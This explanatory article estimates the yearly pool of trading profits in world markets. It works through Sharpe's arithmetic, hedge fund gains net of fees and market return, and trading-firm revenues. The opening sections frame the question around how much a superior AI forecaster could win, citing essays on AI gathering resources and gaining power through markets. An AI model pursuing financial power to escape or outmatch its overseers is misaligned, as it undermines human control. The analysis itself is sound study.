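# The size of the total pool of trading profits in world markets

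## What trading profit is and why its total matters

Trading profit is what someone earns by buying and selling financial assets, beyond what they would have earned by holding the same assets at the same risk. The trading-profit pool is the sum of all winning traders' trading profits in one year, across every market in the world. No exchange or statistical office publishes that total, so anyone who wants it has to estimate it. The total matters because it would help show how much money a mind that could out-predict every trader could win each year, and whether that amount would be strategically significant, meaning large enough to change what its owner can do against states or the largest companies.

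Some writers on AI treat markets as a source of funds for a powerful system. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists imagined machines "outsmarting financial markets". The Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* includes trading among the ways a large population of AI systems might gather resources. Others reply that the sum is small. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's chapter on how a machine might gain power, one reader wrote that hedge-fund trading might bring a system "some billions of dollars", and that to get further it would have to buy companies and run them.

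### Who trades

Hedge funds are private investment funds, open mostly to institutions and rich people, that can borrow, bet on falling prices and trade almost anything. They invest their clients' money for a fee that usually includes a share of the gains. A market maker quotes one price at which it will buy and a slightly higher one at which it will sell, and earns the difference. Bank trading desks do much the same for the bank's clients, in shares, bonds, currencies and made-to-order contracts.

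Proprietary trading firms trade with their own capital for their own profit. Many are high-frequency traders, whose automated systems hold positions for microseconds to minutes and depend partly on being faster than competitors. *Trading and Electronic Markets* (Harris 2015), a guide for investment professionals, describes such traders going in and out of one busy security more than a thousand times a day, usually in small sizes. They mostly make markets or practise arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or a close substitute, where it is more expensive.

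Informed and noise traders differ in why they trade, and any of these firms can be either. An informed trader knows or predicts something about an asset's value that the price does not yet reflect. A noise trader trades for reasons unrelated to value, such as a need for cash, a risk to hedge or a mistaken belief. A hedge fund is a noise trader when it sells good shares because its clients want their money back. Many noise traders still get what they want from trading. Harris points out that savers use markets to save money for later, companies use them to pass risk to someone else, and gamblers enjoy trading.

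### Sharpe's arithmetic

If some investors in a market earn more than the market as a whole, others must earn less. *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) proves this by dividing the investors in a market, such as all the listed shares in a country, into two groups. Passive investors hold every security in proportion to its share of the market's value, so a company that makes up 3% of the market makes up 3% of their portfolios. All other investors are active. The market return, which is what the whole market earns over the year, must equal the average of the passive and active returns, weighted by the money in each group at the start of the year. Passive investors earn exactly the market return because they hold the market. The average active dollar must therefore earn the market return too, before costs, however skilled its managers are.

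In symbols, let P be the passive money, A the active money, m the market return and a the average active return. Then

P × m + A × a = (P + A) × m, and so a = m.

Now split the active money into winners, with capital W and return w, and losers, with capital L and return l. Since together they average m,

W × (w − m) = L × (m − l).

The left side is the winners' excess and the right side is the losers' shortfall. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that passive and active investors each hold $50tn and the market earns 8%. If $25tn of the active money earns 10%, the other $25tn must earn 6%.

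| Group | Money at start | Return | Gain | Gain against the market's 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive investors | $50tn | 8% | $4.0tn | 0 |
| Active winners | $25tn | 10% | $2.5tn | +$0.5tn |
| Active losers | $25tn | 6% | $1.5tn | −$0.5tn |
| Whole market | $100tn | 8% | $8.0tn | 0 |

The pool of trading profits is $0.5tn, although investors as a whole gained $8tn. Those who lost from trading still ended the year $1.5tn richer, but they would have gained $2tn if they had not traded. Many of them may never learn that they lost the $0.5tn difference.

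If research and trading cost every active investor half a percent, the winners keep 9.5%, the losers keep 5.5%, and the average active dollar earns 7.5%, against 8% for the passive investor. (The example treats passive costs as zero, but Sharpe's argument requires only that they be lower than active costs.) The missing $0.25tn goes to analysts, brokers and market makers. Market makers are also traders, so their earnings from investors belong in the pool. A count that covers only investment funds and treats everything else as cost omits those earnings.

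Sharpe's proof also assumes, in a footnote, that passive investors bought before the year began and will sell after it ends. In practice, savers add and withdraw money during the year, and the active traders on the other side supply that liquidity "at a price". Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, similarly objects to the equality because new share issues and index changes force even passive investors to trade. This has a modest effect on the size of the pool, since passive investors also pay into it.

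Sharpe insists on weighting each manager's return by the money under management. If the market earns 8%, a $1bn fund earns 20% and a $99bn fund earns 7%, the plain average of the two funds' returns is 13.5%, well above the market. But in dollars, the small fund made $0.12bn more than the market would have given it and the large one made $0.99bn less, so together they fell short by $0.87bn. Multiplying a plain average of fund returns by the industry's total capital can therefore make a shortfall against the market look like a gain.

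### Why the pool has a limit

The equation makes the two sides equal but doesn't determine their size. Winners at 12% and losers at 4% would also satisfy it, with a pool of $1tn. The size of the pool depends on how much the losing side is willing, or can be induced, to lose.

That is less than one might think, because it is hard to lose steadily by picking the wrong shares. A trader who reliably did so would have as much skill as one who picked the right ones, and could get rich by doing the opposite. Harris concludes that people who underperform year after year do so just because they trade. They buy from someone better informed, or their orders go unfilled exactly when filling them would have been profitable, or they deal through a market maker who has widened the gap between its buying and selling prices to cover its own losses to informed traders. Any of these uninformed investors can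 stop losing by buying an index fund and no longer trading, apart from the small amounts that index funds themselves pay. Harris gives this as the reason for the growth of passive investing.

Informed traders cannot profit from trading with one another, because nobody who knows what a share is worth sells it for less. Profit requires a gap between price and value. In Harris's account, a gap opens when uninformed trading moves the price without any change in value, or when news changes the value before the price adjusts. Analysts who estimate value profit from the first kind of gap, and people who collect news profit from the second.

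Knowledge that everybody has is useless for making a trading profit. If Anyone Builds It's *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to a book about AI, describes an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he liked playing Super Mario Bros. The people who sell him the shares at $14.81 also know about Super Mario.

Even an insight that only one trader has becomes less profitable as that trader uses it. Capital Gains, a finance newsletter, describes a clumsy seller who would ordinarily push a share's price down by 1% in a day. A trader who recognises the pattern buys when the price has fallen by 0.5% and waits for part of the fall to reverse. The buying makes the fall smaller, which leaves less for anyone to exploit, and the next person who searches the price history sees only a mild dip on a busy day. The trader's own purchases have moved the price toward the point at which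 the trade is no longer profitable. This is price impact, the amount by which a trader's orders move the price against them, and it applies however well the trader forecasts.

Competition of this sort shrinks the pool of trading profits but doesn't eliminate it. If prices already reflected all the available information, nobody would pay to collect any, and prices would then stop reflecting new information. Harris therefore argues that active management must be profitable for those who collect and process information at the lowest cost, but only where other people are still willing to trade with them. This is a reason to expect the pool to be larger than zero and much smaller than the total gains on assets, but it isn't enough to estimate the pool's size.

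Luck makes total trading profit hard to measure. If a thousand traders decide by tossing coins, roughly half will beat the market in a given year, before costs, and a sum of all winnings would include theirs. Adding up the results of whole groups, such as all hedge funds or all market makers, helps because the gains of lucky members offset the losses of unlucky ones. But it also offsets the gains of skilled members with the losses of unskilled ones, so a group's net gain over the market tends to understate what its best traders made.

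### Gains, excess returns, liquidity and information

"Trading profit" can mean any of four different sums, so estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more may be estimates of different sums.

Total gains on assets were $8tn in the worked example. Reports that investors "made" trillions in a good year refer to this kind of total, and people earn nearly all of it by owning assets.

Excess return, or alpha, is what remains of a trader's return after subtracting what a passive investment with the same risk would have earned. The part of a fund's return that comes from the market itself is called beta. The comparison has to adjust for risk because an investor can beat the market without skill by borrowing. If the market returns 8%, an investor who borrows at 4% to hold twice as much of it earns 12% on their own money (twice 8%, less 4% interest). That is four points more than the market,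 but the excess return is zero because anybody could have borrowed and done the same.

People who want to trade immediately pay market makers, and others who stand ready to trade, for supplying liquidity. This payment is more like a shopkeeper's margin than a reward for predicting prices.

Profit from information is what informed traders make because they were right about value before the price was.

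The last two overlap in company accounts, so adding them can count the same money twice. Suppose a share is worth $100 and a market maker buys at $99.99 and sells at $100.01. Over a morning, noise traders deal in 100,000 shares and pay one cent on each, or $1,000 in all. Then news arrives that makes the share worth $100.50, and an informed trader buys 1,000 shares at $100.01 before the market maker can change the quote. The informed trader makes $490 and the market maker loses the same amount, keeping $510 of the original $1,000. The pool is the $1,000 that the noise traders paid, with $510 going to liquidity and $490 to information. Adding the market maker's gross $1,000 to the informed trader's $490 would give $1,490, overstating the pool by $490.

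The pool to estimate is the total excess returns of all winning traders, including market makers, because a better trader could hope to take this money from the current winners. One check on the estimate is profit from information, which researchers can measure from prices and orders without seeing anyone's accounts. It should be smaller than the pool because it excludes payment for liquidity. Another check is the losers' total losses, which must match the winners' excess returns.

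### Revenue, profit and wealth

Trading firms rarely publish an excess return. They publish revenue and sometimes profit, and the gap between revenue and profit can be wide even for the same trades in the same year. For example, a firm might gain $1,000m from its trades and pay $100m in exchange fees and other direct trading costs, leaving net trading revenue of $900m. If it then spends $350m on pay, $150m on computers and data lines, and $100m on tax, its owners have a profit of $300m.

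The better figure for the pool is $900m, because the traders won that much from other people in the market and spent money on salaries and machines to do so. A rival who made the same trades with a cheaper staff would win the same $900m and keep more of it. The $300m is a better measure of what the owners could then buy. Some of the difference goes to the exchanges, which, as Harris observes, recover part of high-frequency traders' earnings by selling them fast data feeds.

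The pool is also a flow, measured in dollars per year, whereas wealth is a stock, measured in dollars at a given moment. In the worked example, a winner who took the entire pool every year and saved all of it would need 200 years to accumulate $100tn, the market's starting value, ignoring any return on the savings. A year's pool should therefore be compared with other yearly amounts, such as a country's output or a government's budget, and only an accumulated fortune should be compared with wealth.

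People arguing about trading machines can easily confuse a stock of wealth with a flow of profit. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* worried about a system that gathered "a significant proportion of the world's wealth", trillions of dollars, which is a stock. Another reader expected some billions but gave no period. Whether the two disagree, and by how much, depends on how many years the system keeps trading and who is still willing to trade with it.

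## Counting hedge fund profits and removing the market's return

LCH Investments estimates that hedge funds made a record $543.0bn for their investors in 2025, after fees. LCH is an arm of the Edmond de Rothschild banking group and is known for its yearly ranking of hedge fund managers.

The $543bn figure is not an accurate measure of trading profit, because it omits the fees managers took out of their market gains and includes the market's return, which was high in 2025. Adding back the fees raises the figure, while removing the market's return lowers it and is much harder to do.

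### What LCH counts

According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn $115B In 2025*, LCH's staff talk to founders and managers, read audited accounts and management reports, and fill the gaps with confidential sources and their own estimates. They include gains on the managers' own money in the funds. They exclude funds that track an index but include actively managed share portfolios that never bet on falling prices.

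| Year | Industry's gain after fees | Top 20 managers | Industry's total since 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −$208bn | – | – |
| 2023 | $218bn | $67.0bn | $1,638bn |
| 2024 | $289bn | $93.7bn | $1,927bn |
| 2025 | $543.0bn | $115.8bn | $2,367bn |

The 2022 loss comes from Fortune's *How Ken Griffin's Citadel beat the rest of the hedge fund industry* (2023), and the 2023 figures come from Hedge Fund Alpha's *Great Money Managers*. The yearly result rose by $751bn from 2022 to 2025. Share prices recovered over that period, and managers can't have become that much better at trading in three years. The four-year average is about $210bn.

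LCH's running total for 2025 is $103bn lower than its annual figures imply. Adding 2024's $289bn to the 2023 total gives exactly LCH's 2024 total of $1,927bn. Adding 2025's $543bn to that gives $2,470bn, but LCH reports $2,367bn. LCH doesn't explain the difference in its announcement. It may have revised earlier years downward, changed the set of funds it counts, or made a mistake. The discrepancy seems to come from funds outside the top 20, because the top 20's own running total rose by $115.3bn, close to what they made in the year.

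The yearly figure looks more reliable. HFR, a firm that collects hedge fund data, estimated the industry's 2025 gains at $527.0bn in *Global Hedge Fund Industry Capital Surges Past Historic $5 Trillion Milestone* (2026). Its agreement with LCH's figure is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because LCH gets some of its data on assets and flows from HFR.

Hedge Fund Alpha and Institutional Investor (2026) both quote Rick Sopher, who compiles the ranking, as crediting the top 20 with 41% of the industry's gains in 2025. The correct figure is 21%, or $115.8bn of $543bn. The 41% is the top 20's share of all gains since 1969.

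### Adding back the fees

Hedge fund managers usually charge a management fee, a percentage of the money they manage, and an incentive fee, a percentage of the gains. LCH estimates that funds made $3,722bn before fees between 1969 and 2024 and that managers kept $1,795bn (48.2%) of it as fees, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn Close To $100 Billion In Profits*.

Applying that share to 2025 gives implausibly high fees. If the investors' $543bn were 51.8% of the gain before fees, the gain would be $1,048bn and the fees $505bn. Those fees would be more than 10% of all the money in hedge funds, and few managers charge close to that.

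The lifetime share is so high because it includes the bad years. A management fee of 1.5% takes a tenth of a 15% gain but half of a 3% gain, and investors pay it even when there is no gain. Incentive fees cause a less obvious problem. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2022), in *Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, give the example of an investor who puts $1,000 into a fund that charges 20% of gains. In the first year the fund gains $100 and the manager takes $20. In the second it loses $50, and the manager refunds nothing. But most funds have a high-water mark, a rule that the fund must regain its earlier peak before the manager can charge again, so the investor now holds a credit worth $10 against future fees. When the fund gains $60 in the third year, the fee is only $2. Over three years the investor has paid $22 on net gains of $110, which is exactly 20%.

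An investor who leaves after the second year has paid $20, or 40% of a $50 gain, and loses the credit. After losses, investors tend to leave and managers tend to close funds.

*The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2020) compares the incentive fees set in contracts with those investors actually paid, using nearly 6,000 funds from 1995 to 2016. The average contract set the fee at 19.0% of gains, but investors as a group paid 49.6% of their combined gains. Half of the difference arose because a loss in one fund doesn't reduce the fee in another, and most of the rest because investors withdrew, or managers closed funds, before the funds had recovered their losses. In 2008 the funds lost $147.1bn before fees, and investors still paid $4.4bn in incentive fees.

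The contract rates are a better guide in a year like 2025, when most funds gained. HFR's *Hedge Fund Launches Highest in Four Years as Investors Position for Volatility* (2026) reports an average management fee of 1.33% and an average incentive fee of 15.83%. HFR's figures imply that the industry had $4.51tn at the start of 2025 and $5.15tn at the end, an average of $4.83tn.

- The management fee is 1.33% of $4.83tn, or $64bn.
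- Investors kept 84.17% of the gain that remained after the management fee. That gain was therefore $543bn ÷ 0.8417, or $645bn, and the incentive fee was $102bn.

This estimate treats the industry as one big fund. If the losing funds lost $50bn, the winning funds charged incentive fees on a gain $50bn larger than the industry's net gain, which adds about $9bn in fees. Funds still below an earlier peak charged no incentive fee, which lowers the total.

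The contract rates omit a third charge. Firms that divide their capital among many trading teams often bill investors directly for running costs, mostly the traders' pay. Cambridge Associates' *2024 Hedge Fund Discretionary Expense Summary* (2025) found charges ranging from 0.87% to 12.99% at the firms it reviewed, with a median of 4.53%. These charges can take most of a year's gain. *How expensive are hedge fund fees, really?* (Wainewright, 2025) cites Balyasny Asset Management's main fund, which made as much as 15.2% before costs in 2023 and left its investors with 2.8%.

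Like the fees, these costs count toward the trading-profit pool. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund assets edge to record $5.64tn* (2026) reports $900bn in multi-strategy funds in September 2026, but not all of these funds pass on their costs, and the total was probably smaller in 2025. If the median charge applied to $600bn, it would add $27bn to the pool.

Fees and costs then come to about $193bn, which is 26% of hedge funds' gain before fees of about $736bn. That share is plausible for a record year, because LCH estimates that managers took less than 30% in the industry's early decades, when returns were generally strong.

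### Measuring skill in dollars

The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen proposed a measure of mutual fund skill that can also be used to remove the market's return from hedge fund profits. They take a fund's return before fees, subtract the return on a passive alternative, and multiply the difference by the money in the fund. The result, which they call value added, is a dollar amount.

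A fund's percentage excess return can be a misleading measure of how much it takes from the pool. A manager who beats the passive alternative by 2% with $5bn takes $100m, ten times as much as one who beats it by 10% with $100m. The percentage also falls as a fund grows, because larger orders move prices more and the best ideas run out. If investors keep adding money to a good fund until its excess return after fees is close to zero, a very skilled manager can end up with the same percentage after fees as a mediocre one, despite making more dollars before fees.

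Managers know about this limit. Most of the top 20 turned money away or handed some back in 2025, and Citadel, a large American hedge fund firm, has returned more than $32bn to investors since 2017, according to Institutional Investor.

For the whole industry, let K be the capital, g the return before fees, c the return on cash, m the market return and e the equity exposure. An exposure of 0.35 means that when shares earn 10 points more than cash, the funds' holdings gain 3.5 points from that alone. Value added is then

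V = K × [g − c − e × (m − c)].

### Subtracting the market return

Most of these quantities are known at least roughly. K is $4.83tn and K × g is $736bn. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned 17.9% in 2025, according to Forbes Hrvatska's *Britanski milijader ispisao povijest hedge fondova* (2026). The calculation uses an assumed 4% return on cash.

The equity exposure is much less certain because funds don't publish it, but it can be estimated from HFR's breakdown of the industry's capital. Equity hedge funds, which buy some shares and bet against others, had $1.57tn at the end of 2025. Event-driven funds, which trade around mergers, bankruptcies and similar events, had $1.45tn. Relative-value funds, which bet on price differences between similar assets, had $1.35tn, and macro funds, which bet on whole economies, had $0.79tn. If we guess that the four groups have exposures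 of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, the industry's exposure, weighted by capital, is 0.33.

| Equity exposure | Passive return on the same capital | Excess return before fees | Excess return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 0.20 | $327bn | $409bn | $216bn |
| Middle, 0.35 | $428bn | $308bn | $115bn |
| High, 0.50 | $529bn | $207bn | $14bn |

So in a record year hedge funds as a group added about $200bn to $400bn. If the higher figure is right, nearly all of it went to managers and their staff, and investors would have done about as well with a mix of index funds and cash.

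There are reasons to lean toward the lower figures. Portfolio's *Felbolydultak a befektetési piacok, de egy ügyes szektor parádésan profitált belőle* (2026) reports that the bank BNP Paribas found hedge fund returns in 2025 had their highest correlation with shares in at least five years. Correlation measures how closely two things move together rather than how far, so it doesn't give the exposure directly. But Goldman Sachs (2026) reported that its hedge fund clients' net leverage (roughly, their purchases minus their bets on falling prices, divided by their capital) was near a three-year high. Hedge funds also own shares all over the world, and using a broader index that returned, say, 21% would take another $52bn off the middle case. Bonds had a strong year too, and the calculation counts any passive gain on risky bonds as skill.

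K must be the investors' own money. Reuters' *IMF says hedge funds' market footprint growing, merits closer scrutiny* (2026) puts hedge fund assets at about $13tn, which is much larger than K because it includes assets bought with borrowed money. Multiplying $13tn by a fund's return would overstate the gains. The formula accounts for borrowing through e, since a fund that borrows to buy shares has a higher exposure per dollar of its investors' capital.

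Brown (2025), in *Did Hedge Funds Steal Half Their Investors' Money?*, makes a similar adjustment to the lifetime results of LCH's top 20 managers, the most successful in the industry's history. They made $1,301.1bn before fees. Brown assumes that their funds captured half of the market's movement, which gives a passive return of about 6% a year. Subtracting that return leaves $687.0bn, so nearly half of the gain might have come from cash and shares. Brown warns that the calculation is very rough because it treats twenty different firms as one.

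### TCI and Citadel

TCI Fund Management, Chris Hohn's London firm, earned $18.9bn for its investors in 2025, the largest gain any hedge fund firm has ever made in a year. Institutional Investor's *After a Record 2025, Chris Hohn Is Still Digging Out of a Slump* (2026) calls TCI "essentially a concentrated long-only portfolio", meaning that it owns shares in a few companies and waits for them to rise.

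TCI made $18.9bn, a return of 27.8%, so it had about $68bn invested. That money would have earned $12.2bn in an S&P 500 index fund. TCI made $6.7bn more than that, about a third of its total profit.

Citadel made $7.4bn, and its main fund returned 10.2%, well below the S&P 500. But Citadel mostly uses strategies that don't depend on rising prices. If its exposure to the market was zero, the fair comparison is with cash. At a 10.2% return, $7.4bn implies capital of about $73bn, which would have earned $2.9bn in cash at 4%, leaving an excess of $4.5bn. After both firms' profits are adjusted, TCI's is one and a half times Citadel's, down from more than two and a half times.

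Much of TCI's remaining $6.7bn may also have come from one company. Its largest American holding was the aircraft engine maker GE Aerospace, whose shares rose 85% in 2025. A stake worth $8bn in January would have gained $6.8bn over the year, $5.4bn more than the same sum invested in the index. Perhaps Hohn understood the company better than the people who sold him the shares, but one year's results aren't enough to tell. TCI was down 2% in the first ten months of 2026.

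### A longer record

The industry total has the same weakness. In 2024 the S&P 500 returned about 25% and cash about 5%. Applying the same steps to LCH's $289bn for that year gives an excess return before fees of about −$95bn in the middle case, so $308bn is not a normal year's result. Some managers may still have won in 2024, because the −$95bn is net of the losing managers' results. It also compares funds that trade all over the world with an American index in one of its best years.

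The 22 years that Ben-David and colleagues studied give a steadier figure. Investors in their sample paid management fees of 1.51% of assets a year and incentive fees of 1.93%, or 3.44% in total. These fees were 63.6% of what the funds earned above the return on cash, so the funds must have earned about 5.4% a year more than cash before fees, of which investors kept about 2 percentage points.

Ben-David and colleagues did not adjust for risk, so the market's contribution still has to be subtracted. If shares earned 6 percentage points a year more than cash over the long run, an exposure of 0.35 accounts for 2.1 of the 5.4 points and leaves 3.3. On average capital in 2025, that is about $160bn a year. The low exposure gives about $205bn, and the high exposure about $115bn.

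In the middle case, the excess return of 3.3% is slightly less than the 3.44% that investors paid in fees. Hedge funds as a group would then have had real skill, worth well over $100bn a year at the industry's current size, but their managers would have taken all of that money in fees.

Even these figures may be too high for the present. The funds in the sample managed far less than $4.83tn, and some funds earn less as they grow. LCH also reports that returns before fees have fallen over the past two decades. But these figures are net of losses, so the winners alone took more. HFR found that the best tenth of the funds in its main index returned 47.3% on average in 2025, while the worst tenth lost 11.3%.

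### Funds that close and funds that don't report

Few hedge funds publish their results, and those that report to a database do so by choice. Only 1,217 of the 5,917 funds in the Ben-David sample survived to the end, a count quoted by the investment writer Swedroe. Averaging only the survivors' results would leave out most of the failures. Rubinstein (2026) writes in *متاعب صناديق التحوط تكشف مخاطر الأموال الساخنة* that the AI fund Situational Awareness collapsed in July. If it has since closed, a list of the hedge funds operating today would also omit it.

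Databases can also make surviving funds look better than they were. A manager may run a new fund for two years without reporting its results, then start reporting and add the earlier years to the record only if they were good, which researchers call backfill. Ben-David and colleagues deleted backfilled results, used files that keep the history of funds that had dropped out, and included a fund only after it had reached $5m.

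Returns from a failing fund's final months are harder to recover, because its manager may stop reporting. If funds with 2% of the industry's capital lost half that capital after their last report, a count that omitted those losses would overstate profits by $48bn.

Some successful funds are also missing from the commercial databases, since a manager who doesn't want new money has little reason to advertise. The research firm PivotalPath criticizes LCH's fee estimate for this reason. According to Wainewright, PivotalPath's index includes many large funds that the databases lack, and the managers' share of gains since 1998 is 34% in that index, compared with about half in LCH's estimate.

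Even totals for a single year vary by source. HFR estimates that investors added $115.8bn to hedge funds in 2025, but Goldman Sachs' *Hedge funds have momentum after posting double-digit returns last year* (2026) puts the figure at $79bn. The industry's capital grows by the sum of new money and investment gains, so if HFR is right about the growth and Goldman about the new money, the gains were about $37bn larger than HFR estimated.

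LCH's count also leaves out some of the trading profits that firms earn for their owners after doing well enough to stop needing clients. When a manager formally stops running money for outside investors, LCH usually freezes the firm's total, as it did with Moore, which had returned all of its outside capital.

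## Counting the income of trading firms, banks and commodity houses

Trading firms and banks took in about $375bn from trading in 2025, roughly half of what hedge funds gained before fees. The estimate comes from the research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich. The Financial Times reported the firm's figures, and Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) summarises them.

| Business | 2025 revenue | Change from 2024 |
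|---|---|---|
| Non-bank firms, proprietary trading and investment | $84.3bn | almost +60% |
| Non-bank firms, market making | $30.2bn | +20% |
| Banks, all trading | $260.7bn | +13% |

The non-bank firms, such as Jane Street and Citadel Securities, trade with their owners' capital and borrowed money. They earn less than half as much as the banks' trading desks, but their revenue grew by about $36bn in 2025, compared with $30bn for the banks. Crisil doesn't know whether 2025 was a lasting change or a peak.

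Removing the market's return was the hardest correction for hedge funds, but it matters less for most trading firms because they use a small amount of capital many times over. Citadel Securities had $13.2bn of its own capital in mid-2025, according to IFR's *Trading titans diverge, as Jane Street’s prop push pays off* (2025), and took in $12.2bn over the year. The same capital would have earned $0.5bn in cash at 4%. The bigger problem is that "trading revenue" also includes fees, interest on loans and gains on long-term investments.

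### What the revenue pays for

Banks mostly earn their trading revenue from clients. Suppose a manufacturer wants to fix the exchange rate on $1bn of future sales. The bank quotes a rate 0.1% worse than the market's, offsets the position with other traders the same day, and keeps about $1m without forecasting anything. Banks also lend hedge funds money to buy shares, and commonly report the income as part of their trading business. A bank that borrows $100m at 4.5% and lends it at 5% makes $500,000 a year.

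Some clients pay a bank to take on a risk they don't want. A pension fund that wants to sell $200m of a rarely traded bond may accept 0.3% less than the going price, which gives the bank a $600,000 discount. The bank may need a week to resell the bond, and if the price moves by 1% in that time, it gains or loses $2m. Over hundreds of such trades, these gains and losses tend to cancel out, and the bank keeps the discounts. Better price forecasts would help the bank, but it can earn the discounts without them.

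Market makers also earn their income from the margin between buying and selling prices, but that income depends on forecasting more than this suggests. In the earlier example of the $100 share, a market maker earned $1,000 from noise traders and lost $490 to an informed trader who traded at its quote before it could change it. If it had predicted the rise and moved its quote in time, it would have kept the whole $1,000. Good forecasts appear in a market maker's accounts as smaller losses, so the income from forecasting is hard to separate from payment for the service.

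The proprietary category is the most varied. Jane Street started in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade on an exchange like a company's. If an ETF trades at $50.05 and the shares it holds are worth $50.00, a trader can sell the ETF, buy the holdings, and make five cents when the prices converge. This takes little foresight if both trade at the same moment, but much more if the fund holds Japanese shares and Tokyo is closed, because the trader has to estimate the current value of shares that last traded hours ago. The category also includes bets on the direction of prices over days or weeks, and company stakes that a firm has held for years.

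### The largest firms

| Firm | 2025 trading revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6bn | Documents seen by Reuters, and unnamed sources |
| JPMorgan | $35.8bn | Listed company that publishes accounts |
| Hudson River Trading | about $12.3bn | Unnamed sources |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2bn | Unnamed sources |

These figures come from Sen (2026), who covers trading firms for Reuters. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) gives the same total for Jane Street, also from unnamed people. The match makes the total somewhat more credible, although both reporters may have spoken to the same people. Jane Street took in about $11m for each of its 3,500 employees.

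The three non-bank firms earn their money in different ways. According to IFR, a magazine about capital markets, Citadel Securities mainly trades with the customers of online brokers and holds most positions for milliseconds to seconds. (Ken Griffin founded both Citadel Securities and the hedge fund firm Citadel, but they are separate businesses.) Hudson River holds positions for five minutes on average and keeps a quarter of them overnight. Jane Street looks for mispricings that can last minutes or hours, and makes larger bets on the direction of prices. Early high-frequency traders relied on latency arbitrage, trading on a price change before slower participants could react, but that no longer describes any of the three well.

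Jane Street's results for the second quarter of 2025 suggest that even a trading firm can earn part of its income from a rising market. It made $10.1bn, 40% more than in the previous quarter, while Citadel Securities' revenue fell by 29% to $2.4bn. Volatility, which usually helps market makers, had dropped after an early burst in April, and share prices were rising strongly. IFR attributes Jane Street's result to successful bets on direction. If those bets were mostly on rising prices, part of the $10.1bn was market return.

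IFR's growth rates imply about $7.2bn for Jane Street's first quarter, and Bloomberg reports $15.5bn for the fourth, which leaves $6.8bn for the third. The fourth quarter was therefore about $7.5bn above the average of the other three. Bloomberg and Reuters both say that rising valuations of private companies lifted the year's results, so a large part of that difference may have come from them. But the $7.5bn is only a rough guide to those gains, since the firm may have traded unusually well late in the year and some of its stakes probably rose earlier.

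Indian regulators allege that Jane Street's strategies in the country's options market were manipulation, and the firm says they were arbitrage. IFR writes that for short periods Jane Street accounted for a quarter of the trading in the shares involved. If the regulators are right, some of the firm's revenue came from pushing prices rather than predicting them. That revenue would still belong in the pool, because other traders lost the money, but a forecaster couldn't earn it legally.

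### From revenue to profit

Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026), which again relies on unnamed people, reports that Citadel Securities earned about $6.5bn in 2025 before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, or 53% of revenue. (Depreciation and amortisation spread the cost of things like computers and software over the years they are used.) Jane Street kept a larger share in the second quarter of 2025, with an operating profit of $6.9bn on revenue of $10.1bn, or 68%, according to IFR.

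Investment gains can raise a trading firm's margin. If a firm's stake in a private company gains $1bn in value, its revenue rises by $1bn, but it pays no extra exchange fees and needs no extra data lines. A very high margin can therefore be a sign that some of the revenue didn't come from trading.

Virtu Financial is much smaller, but it is listed and so must publish its accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, its market-making business had revenue of $1.01bn and adjusted net trading income of $579.9m, according to Finance Magnates' *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips*. Adjusted net trading income corresponds to net trading revenue, the right measure for the pool, because it excludes costs such as payments to the brokers who send Virtu their customers' orders. Using the $1.01bn would overstate Virtu's contribution by about three-quarters.

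The choice of measure also affects the profit margin. Virtu reported a 62% margin for the third quarter of 2026, dividing adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation ($438m) by adjusted net trading income ($704m), according to Benzinga's *Virtu Finl Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. In the first half of the year, it had net income of $631.5m on revenue of $2.29bn, a margin of 28%. The 62% margin is the better one for comparing Virtu with Jane Street, because Jane Street's published figure is also net of direct trading costs.

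Even the $704m includes fees for carrying out other people's orders, which aren't trading profit. Virtu made $2m a day from these execution services and $9m a day from market making, which would come to about $2.3bn a year on its trading capital of $3.4bn. Nobody earns two-thirds of their capital every year by passively holding assets, so nearly all of the $2.3bn is excess return.

One-off items can distort revenue at transparent firms too. Revenue from Virtu's execution services fell by 19.1% in the second quarter of 2026, to $173.5m, because the year-earlier figure included a $67.0m gain from selling a business called RFQ-hub. Without that gain, revenue would have risen by about 18%.

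### Jane Street's record half-year and its July loss

Jane Street made $16.1bn of trading revenue and $10.3bn of profit in the first quarter of 2026, according to people who spoke to Sen (2026). Sen credits the firm's medium-frequency strategies, which hold positions for several minutes to days, and its stakes in AI companies. Sen reports that revenue rose more than 40% from a year earlier, but it more than doubled if revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was about $7.2bn, as IFR's growth rates imply.

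Hudson River Trading had revenue of $11.4bn in the second quarter, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and a net profit of $7.4bn, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*. Citadel Securities' trading revenue more than tripled to $7.3bn, and its net income was $3.3bn, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities’ Second-Quarter Trading Revenue Slumps 8.4%* (2025) gives the year-earlier revenue as $2.39bn. All of these figures come from unnamed people. The war in Iran and large swings in AI-related shares had made markets volatile, so investors traded more and paid more to do it.

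Jane Street lost about $15bn in July, its first losing month in roughly a decade, but its revenue for the year so far was still more than $40bn after the loss. Both figures come from one unnamed person cited in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month in a decade* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026).

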